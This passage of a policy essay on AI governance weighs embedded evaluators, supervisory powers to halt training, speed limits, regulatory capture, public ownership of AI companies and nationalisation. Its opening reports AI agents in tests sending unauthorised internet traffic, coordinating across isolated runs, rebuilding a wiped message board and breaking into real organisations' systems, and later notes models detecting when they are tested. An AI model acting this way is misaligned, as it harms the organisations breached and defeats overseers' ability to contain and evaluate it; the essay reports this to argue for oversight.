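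The value of this access depends on what insiders can see that outsiders can't. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. In the meantime, the agents communicated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. When OpenAI wiped the message board they were using, the agents built a new one within days. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

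An outside evaluator on site in May could have asked what the traffic was and told the public if the answer was unsatisfactory. But OpenAI's own staff had full access and still missed the problem, so access alone doesn't guarantee that an evaluator would have found it. An outside evaluator's main advantage is independence, because they have no product launch that depends on the answer.

How independent the evaluators would be is the main concern of Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*. Amodei compared his plan with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The paper argues that banking supervision works because of three features that his September plan lacks:

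- The bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, because the money comes from the state or a levy on the industry.
- The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning and then to an order.
- If all else fails, the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

An evaluator who can only inspect and publish findings is closer to an auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no leading AI developer had said who outside the company could stop anything it did. The companies kept that decision, while independent evaluators could warn, governments could regulate within their own borders, and investors could withhold money but mostly rewarded speed.

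One proposal would turn evaluators into supervisors. Developers would pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named executive, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The chief executive couldn't dismiss the supervisor, who could halt training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

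Developers could create this arrangement by contract before any law did. In the nineteenth century, New York's banks gave their clearing house, the body that settled payments between them, the power to examine members and suspend those that failed the examination. The United States had no central bank then, and supervision under statute later replaced the clearing house's role. But a developer ordered to stop work worth billions could leave the scheme or move abroad. The paper therefore suggests that the power to stop work should take effect only once enough developers have signed, and concedes that lasting supervision needs a law.

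The paper's proposal is more developed than the evidence for it. The paper lists fifty older institutions in which someone could say no, from football refereeing to ship quarantine, but its authors picked the examples themselves. The list shows that such powers are common, but not how often they work. Three of the authors also develop tools for the kind of decision records the paper recommends. The list does include failures, such as Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. A regulator might hesitate even longer to stop an AI company whose shares millions of people own.

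### Speed limits and a paced frontier

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how they would extend the earlier proposals. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. The government could stop an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement. The other two principles concern speed.

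One proposal would require developers to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, as Parekh notes. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of *w* days, the company has to work at the old speed, so it finishes the next model later by:

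delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. The rule causes little delay if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is close have little reason to fear the rule. The delay grows as self-improvement speeds up. A developer whose every new model helped build the next could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and four to six with the longer one, however fast research became.

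The rule would need to define "new model" carefully, because a developer that improved one model in many small steps might otherwise claim that the waiting period never began. Inspectors would also need to see which models the researchers were using, which is one reason the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators.

A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has finished checking the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each company publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to review it. The company would state in advance which tests and investigations it had to complete before taking the next step. If reviews kept falling behind, it would build up "review debt", unanswered questions about one model carried into the next. OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic its engineers had noticed in May, so a wait of 14 days would have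 been too short, though 60 to 90 days might have been enough.

Amodei's other principle is to pace the frontier, which means letting models become more capable only as fast as safety work can keep up. In September he considered limiting the computing power developers could use to make models more capable. By November he preferred capability thresholds. For example, a developer whose model passed a certain level of hacking skill could continue only if its safeguards were strong enough for that level. A computing limit is easier to measure, but it slows careful and careless companies equally. A threshold rewards companies for improving their safeguards, but it relies on tests, and some models can detect when someone is testing them.

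Alaga and Schuett proposed a similar scheme several years earlier in *Coordinated pausing*. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would notify the others, and all of them would pause the related work until they had adequate safeguards. Such an agreement between competitors could break competition law, so Amodei wants government support for it. His November version would give the decision to a qualified agency. Parekh calls the combined powers close to a "license to train", because the agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent.

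Anthropic has also slowed its own work, postponing the main training of its next model from November until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Its share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors didn't react badly to a six-week delay, though they might react differently to a delay of a year.

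OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. But Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Both companies now say publicly that the pace of AI development needs limits, but they disagree about whether anyone else should enforce them.

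### Regulating models, uses or companies

Laws and proposals for regulating AI differ in what they cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want most rules to apply to uses, such as diagnosing patients or deciding on loans. The EU's systemic-risk rules and Amodei's June proposal apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to companies instead. They would identify those companies by something like their annual spending on AI research and development.

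They object to computing thresholds because training is only one way to make a model capable. A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Either method can produce a dangerous system that never crosses the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold also starts to cover small companies with unremarkable models. A spending test, set at perhaps $1 billion a year, would cover the few companies at the frontier however they made their progress, and a start-up would know in advance that the law didn't apply to it.

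Rules on uses miss dangers that arise inside the developer. A thief could steal a model before anyone had used it, and a developer could automate its own research without selling a product. These dangers depend on how the whole company behaves, including its security, its tests, its internal use of models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns. Governments already supervise banks as whole institutions, as well as their individual loans, because a bank can fail through many small decisions that each looked acceptable.

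Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little, so it would have to work alongside other rules. Techniques spread, and a laboratory with a modest budget may eventually copy what the leaders did. The approach is also of little use once anyone can download a model because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would still help, because it works regardless of who made the model.

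Legislators are combining the approaches. SB 53 uses a computing threshold and a revenue threshold, and requires a framework that covers the company's internal use of models. Amodei's proposals have moved in the same direction, from testing products in June to supervising the company's research in November. This shift follows from the forecast of recursive self-improvement. If the greatest danger comes from what a developer does with a model before selling it, rules on products and customers don't cover it. But supervising five or six companies would leave most of the problem unaddressed if the main dangers come from hospitals, banks and criminals using AI badly.

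### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that a company asking for regulation wants protection from competition. Axios predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would lead people to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Much of the cost of oversight is fixed, so large companies can bear it most easily. If testing, security and inspection cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.07% of its recent annual revenue on them, while a rival with $500 million in revenue would spend 10%. Regulators might also come to depend on the largest developers for expertise and information, and their staff might hope to work for those developers later.

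Amodei's main reply, which Lawfare says he makes repeatedly, is that the rules should spare companies that aren't at the frontier. A high threshold protects start-ups that build on other companies' models, but it does less for a company about to become a serious competitor, because that is when the costs begin.

The compulsory testing in his proposal favours large companies, but the speed limit would do most to slow the developer whose new models help its research most, which is probably the leader. A weaker rival would lose only a few days per generation and could narrow the gap. The speed limit would therefore be a strange rule for Anthropic to propose if it wanted only to protect its lead. The proposal's rules would also bind Anthropic, whose business plan relies on recursive self-improvement.

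The details of a proposal are better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's motives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI published in June, eight days before Anthropic published its own. OpenAI spelled out the override of state laws in far more detail than how to measure dangers, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If the framework had been enacted in that form, it could have removed the states' rules long before a working federal system replaced them.

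Amodei takes the opposite position on state laws. He wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas, and says that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to leave itself open to stricter state laws and lawsuits from injured customers.

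The government could also abuse its power over the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts. An official who could also block Anthropic's models could have put much more pressure on the company. Amodei would guard against such abuse by limiting the blocking power to a few named risks and requiring a fixed procedure. Giving developers a quick appeal to a court would also help, but judges would have to assess technical evidence that experts dispute.

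### The White House Accord and the federal deadlock

The White House has so far chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now uses for AI. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

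1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

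These promises are sensible and address the area where SaferAI found the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. All six signatories appear in its study, and none reached 50% for governance. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text leaves open the possibility that laws may eventually make sense, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

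The accord also leaves the final decision inside the company. An independent board committee means little where one founder can replace the directors, as Zuckerberg can at Meta. Basu notes that on the accord's first day, The New York Times published a report on how OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A law might not have made the leaders listen, but it could have let the people who raised the concerns report them to someone else.

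The states remain the main source of binding American rules on AI, and the administration wants to limit those rules. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls this set of laws inconsistent and costly. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House also proposed legislation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the plan, which would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it.

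Other members of Congress want the opposite. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI law. It will need Trump's signature unless enough Republicans join them to override a veto.

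## Sharing ownership and profits with the public

Rules on testing and speed leave an AI developer's profits with its shareholders. In June 2026, President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both said the public should own part of the leading AI companies. The strength of the case for public ownership depends mainly on how much income AI moves from workers to company owners.

### When ownership matters

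Workers receive roughly 60% of US national income, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. In a $30 trillion economy, each percentage point that moves from wages to profits is worth $300 billion a year. The federal government could compensate the people who lost income from a one-point shift by raising about 6% more revenue, but a 30-point shift would give owners an extra $9 trillion a year, more than the federal government now spends. Families without shares would then depend on whatever the government could collect from shareholders.

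The size of the shift depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with AI when AI gets cheaper. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms use 5% more of it per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and firms spend less on AI relative to wages. If they use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and they spend more on AI relative to wages. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Windfall Clause* that wages rise with automation when the elasticity is below 1, whereas labour's share of income falls when it is above 1.

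Higher profits could still be spread among thousands of firms. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to expect a few winners, such as that a general system may be able to apply what it learns in one industry to others, but they say economists are far from agreeing on this. Competition from cheap open models would pass much of the gain to customers as lower prices, leaving less profit to share.

Governments can rely on ordinary taxes and benefits if AI's effects are modest. If AI transforms the economy slowly, they would have years to raise those taxes as the change appeared in economic statistics. The case for public ownership is strongest if a few companies soon earn a large share of the world's income, because people's living standards would then depend largely on what they own.

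A public stake can provide income, control, or both. Non-voting shares would provide income, while a "golden share" like the one in U.S. Steel provides control. The argument from lost wages supports a public claim on income. Public control needs a separate argument that public representatives would make better decisions than the current directors.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract that an AI company would sign voluntarily, promising to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest defining a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion, several times what any company earns today. The company would sign the contract with a separate body, which would distribute the money and could enforce the contract.

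The obligation rises with profits on a sliding scale, like income tax. A company would owe a nominal amount as it approached a windfall, then a growing share of each further slice of profit, up to half. For example, a scale might charge nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% above that. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing, and one that earned $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion, or 12% of its profits. But ten companies that earned $300 billion each would owe only $18 billion between them, even though the same $3 trillion would have gone to shareholders. The clause therefore deals with concentration in a single company much better than with a general shift from wages to profits.

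A windfall clause is attractive because people with different forecasts can all accept it. A company that expects AI to have modest effects can sign without expecting to pay anything. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors may lawfully sign because the expected cost is low and the promise earns goodwill from staff, customers and governments. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, which is also when the public most needs companies to sign. OpenAI made a similar bargain when it capped investors' returns, but it abandoned the cap when it needed more capital.

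High rates could also discourage investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return between 5% and 7.5% after a corporate tax of 25% and a 50% donation, depending on whether the donation was tax-deductible. Many companies would reject a risky project at that return. But the top rate applies only to profits above 10% of world output, and a company that large might already have too much power.

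### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments, and this one would own half of every large AI company. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Conglomerates such as Google would have 90 days to split off their AI businesses, so that the fund would take a share of only those businesses.

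Companies would pay in new shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury, halving everyone else's stake. Sanders describes this as a one-time 50% tax, but the text also requires a company to hand over matching shares whenever it issues more, including to employees. If a company then sold new investors a 10% stake, the fund would stay at 50% and the earlier private owners would drop from 50% to 40%. Without the matching rule, the fund and the earlier private owners would each drop to 45%. Raising money, which AI companies have to do constantly, would therefore reduce the earlier private owners' stake by twice as much.

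The threshold is also abrupt. A robotics company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, but with $201 million it would lose half its equity, so a founder near the threshold would have good reason to turn away customers.

The Treasury would receive half of each class of shares, so super-voting stock would not protect a founder's voting power. If Meta's AI business were separated with the same shareholders and voting rules, Mark Zuckerberg would hold 30% of its votes instead of 60%. Read literally, the bill would also give the Treasury its own copy of the special Anthropic share that lets a trust elect most of the directors.

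A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms and could not own any part of an AI company. The president could remove them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. The commission's representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

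Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation" on the boards. The fund might get considerably more, because many small shareholders never vote. A single holder with half the votes would usually win every seat, and the bill directs the commission to fill as many seats as it can.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

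### What the fund could pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would start with shares worth $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion. Divided among about 342 million US residents, that is $1,023 each, consistent with the office's promise of "more than $1,000".

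The arithmetic is right, but the companies may not have the cash to fund the payouts. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from dividends. Large American technology companies usually pay dividends worth less than 1% of their share price. At 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half and receive the same dividend. Some chip makers earn enough to pay large dividends, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI still makes heavy losses, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable.

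The fund could raise cash by selling 5% of its shares each year, but the public would lose votes with each sale. The fund would fall below half ownership in the first year, and after about 14 years it would have sold half its shares.

The $7 trillion is also a valuation from before the levy. Investors would pay less for companies whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit, and which had to issue shares to the government whenever they issued shares to anyone else. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion, and a full 5% payout would be about $720 a person. Part of the $7 trillion is guesswork, since companies such as OpenAI have no public share price. The bill lets the Treasury value them by their latest private sale of shares or by appraisal.

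Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would lose no purchase money, because it would pay nothing for the shares, but anyone who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The AI fund would base its payout on its average value over a single year, so a crash would quickly reduce payments to households.

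Higher valuations would eventually raise the payments. The table shows what each US resident would receive at different values of the whole industry, assuming a full 5% payout. Sanders's estimate implies an industry value of $14 trillion, and Amodei thinks $30 trillion is plausible.

| Value of AI companies | With a 5% public stake | With a 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | $100 a year | $1,000 a year |
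| $30 trillion | $220 a year | $2,200 a year |
| $280 trillion | $2,000 a year | $20,000 a year |

Only the bottom right figure is large enough to replace a wage, and reaching it would require AI companies to be worth more than twice the world's current annual output. Under a modest forecast, even public ownership of half the industry would give people a useful supplement to their income but far too little to live on. A fund set up now would have to grow about twentyfold before it could support people who had lost their jobs.

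### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5%

Two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told reporters that he was discussing ways for Americans to share in AI's success. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Five days later he predicted that the public would become "very rich" and said he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). His remarks surprised some of the companies (Washington Examiner, *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*), and the White House had not said when or where the meeting would be (NOTUS, *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*). Trump did not say what percentage the public would receive. Even if the government took every share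 in a $14 trillion industry, it would have only about $41,000 of stock for each resident.

The Trump administration had already taken about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, in connection with a grant from the previous administration, and it has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid. That is an excellent return, though chip shares in general rose over the same period.

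Sam Altman had also been promoting the idea. He asked to see Sanders in early June and told him that he could not support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea (Fortune, 2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake through a public wealth fund. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). That is about $125 of stock for each resident, which would pay $6 a year at Sanders's rate.

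OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a source who said the talks were very preliminary. The government took its Intel shares under an existing law on chip subsidies, but a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress.

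Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. They had some reason for suspicion, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If OpenAI only wanted to share its wealth, it could give the shares to a charity or directly to citizens, without making the government that reviews its models a shareholder.

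### Earning from a company while restraining it

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government can't stay neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). If regulators adopted a rule that lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its full annual payout would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would be more likely to notice the smaller payment than a disaster the rule had prevented.

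Governments already have a milder version of this conflict, because they tax profits. The US federal government takes 21% of corporate profits. OpenAI's proposal would give it 5% of the shares, and so 5% of the remaining 79%, which would raise its total only slightly, to about 25%. Sanders's bill would give it half the shares and nearly triple its total, to about 60%. But even a small stake can bias officials if the government holds shares in only one company. The government taxes the profits of OpenAI's competitors too, so owning shares only in OpenAI would give it a new reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic.

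Supporters of public ownership reply that private shareholders have a worse conflict of interest, because they receive the profits from a dangerous model while most of the harm falls on other people. A fund that represents the whole public, they argue, would have to weigh both the profits and the harm. Sanders's bill tries to ensure this by including public safety among the commission's goals and letting it sacrifice profit. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter, and it couldn't use the fund to bail out a failing AI company.

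Sanders wants votes as well as income because he thinks the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". A board can stop a company from launching a product that will destroy jobs, which a regulator enforcing safety law generally can't do. Wilkins and Tucker also see the question as whether the public will have any say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. They criticise Trump for buying shares with little public discussion, but point out that European governments have long held stakes in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault, partly to keep jobs at home.

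Neither side has a close precedent. The German state of Lower Saxony owns part of Volkswagen, but it doesn't decide whether each new car is too dangerous to release. The US government has made money on its Intel stake, but it hasn't yet had to choose between the share price and public safety.

Sanders's commission would also have representatives on the boards of competing companies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that US law forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies, because the companies might coordinate. The bill bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but it gives its representatives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same five goals. If they all voted to delay a type of model for safety reasons, a court would struggle to decide whether they had broken the ban. People who want the whole industry to slow down might welcome the delay,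 but the representatives would be making national policy in boardrooms, and nobody could sue them for putting the bill's goals first.

A government could reduce the conflict by assigning profits and safety decisions to separate bodies. An independent fund could hold the same proportion of non-voting shares in every developer, while a regulator with no share in the profits decided which models were safe. Sanders's commission would combine the two roles. Separating them would remove the commission's power to block lawful but harmful decisions, so Sanders would have to persuade Congress to forbid them.

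### Taxing profits instead

When OpenAI's offer became public, the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." A profits tax gives the state much the same income as a non-voting stake without requiring anyone to value the company or design a commission. If competition moves AI profits from model developers to banks or drug companies that use their models, a general profits tax would still give the state a share, while the Sanders fund might hold half-stakes in businesses that earn very little.

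Owning shares has an advantage over taxing profits when a company's value grows long before its profits do. OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and would owe little or nothing under a tax on profits. A public stake acquired now would gain from any later boom, even if OpenAI reinvested its earnings for years or moved its profits to a country with low taxes. But the stake would produce no cash until the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares, so it wouldn't guarantee help for somebody who loses a job next year.

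Other taxes would bring in money sooner. One proposal is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In 2017, Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in a similar way to the workers they replace. Developers would owe such taxes even while making losses, but would pass much of the cost on to users. A hospital that used AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a company that used it to replace its clerks.

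Amodei wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentioned giving every citizen a capital account. Some advocates of public ownership distrust taxes because a later legislature can cut them, and owners who had become vastly richer would lobby for cuts. But a later government can also sell its shares. Wilkins and Tucker note that the television host Joe Scarborough has already called for the equity stakes taken by the Trump administration to be privatised.

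The choice between taxing AI companies and owning part of them is less urgent if AI's effects are modest or slow, since governments can adjust tax rates as profits appear. If a few companies might soon earn a large share of world income, a small non-voting stake would be a sensible addition to taxes. It would cost little if the forecast proved wrong, and the public would own something before the companies became too powerful to tax.

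### Open Global Investment

Sanders justifies his levy by saying that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. That reasoning supports paying people everywhere, but his fund would pay only Americans. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from natural resources the state already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in companies that private investors funded.

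In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively proposes leaving AI developers in private hands and encouraging people and governments all over the world to buy shares in them. This arrangement avoids both objections. He regards the present system as an imperfect version of it.

In one version, a single American company leads the development of AGI. Anyone could buy its ordinary shares, which would carry one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, or for founders and other key parties. China could also invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government could still block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. In another version, several companies compete,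 much as they do now.

Bostrom relies on property rights because courts and investors already know how to enforce them, while a new international body would take years to set up. He also hopes rival governments would feel less need to race if they owned part of the winner.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer to the world than full nationalisation by the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the population shares everything equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so an AI project owned equally by all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

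The comparison is correct but limited, because both figures describe a world in which most people own almost nothing. Open shareholding does little for people who can't afford shares. Bostrom answers that governments and charities could buy shares on poor people's behalf, and that taxes on the company's profits would pay for public services in many countries.

People who buy shares, unlike those who are given them, pay for the profits that other investors already expect, so they become rich only if the company does better than that. SpaceX shares, for example, performed weakly after the company's record stock market listing, according to The Decoder. Letting anyone invest spreads the risks and gains of later growth, but the founders and early backers keep what they have already made.

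The promise not to expropriate may be the weakest part of the plan. If AI sent most of the world's income to shareholders, voters without shares would have a strong reason to elect a government that would break the promise. Bostrom suggests writing it into treaties and spreading the company's data centres across several countries, so that other governments could seize some of them if the United States broke the promise. A US president who considered AGI vital to national security would be unlikely to allow this arrangement.

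## Government control, international projects and prohibition

Bostrom's plan works only if the US government promises never to seize the leading AI company and then keeps that promise. Many people who share his expectations about AI think the government should not make this promise. They argue that if AI will soon matter as much as nuclear weapons, a private company should not own it, just as a private company should not own a missile force. They disagree about what should replace the company.

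| Proposal | Who decides | Who owns the models | What its supporters need to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The president, through defence and intelligence agencies | The state, or contractors under its orders | Superintelligence is years away, and whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage |
| Nationalisation | A public agency that answers to the government or legislature | The state | AI is too dangerous or powerful for private owners, however fast it develops |
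| International laboratory, like CERN | Member countries, with one vote each | The members jointly | Effects will be very large, but slow enough to negotiate a treaty |
| International consortium, like Intelsat | Member countries, with votes in proportion to investment | The members, in the same proportion | Effects will be very large and may come within years |
| Ban on superintelligence | Governments, under a treaty | Nobody | Superintelligence is possible and nobody knows how to control it |

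### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, predicted a national AGI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that automated researchers might then make a decade's progress in a year. He believed no start-up could handle that, so he expected the US government to step in by 2027 or 2028. The companies might survive as contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but he expected the core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and work under a government chain of command.

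Theft was central to Aschenbrenner's argument. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies the file has the model. He thought that no private company could protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. A country with a lead could use some of that time for safety work, but it would have to race if rivals stole its model. This reasoning depends on a forecast of very fast change. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a one-year lead matters little, and a secret project would lack the customers from whom developers learn.

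A project meant to beat China might also provoke it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival which believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. This objection becomes stronger the more seriously both governments take Aschenbrenner's forecast.

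No such project is publicly known. Sam Altman has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that nationalisation didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported.

### Nationalisation for public safety

Spencer Ackerman, an American national security journalist, wants the state to take over the AI companies because he considers them dangerous, whether or not they are winning a race. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, but he doesn't commit to a forecast. He writes in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and that both may be true.

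Ackerman is especially scornful of a draft bill that Anthropic supports. It would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm. That is unfair, since Amodei wants injured people to remain free to sue. Still, the bill would leave smaller disasters to be remedied only after they happen.

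Many readers took Ackerman's column as a call for a bailout, because France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the AI companies' owners should get nothing. But the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. At Anthropic's offer price and OpenAI's last reported valuation, buying the two companies would cost about $2.35 trillion, roughly a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

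Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put military needs ahead of other customers' orders. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (November 2025), he writes that when the AI bubble bursts and the companies ask for help, the government could use the act to set contract prices barely above confiscation or put the companies into receivership. He acknowledges two legal limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry to keep it running during a labour dispute, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. He suggests that Congress restore that power.

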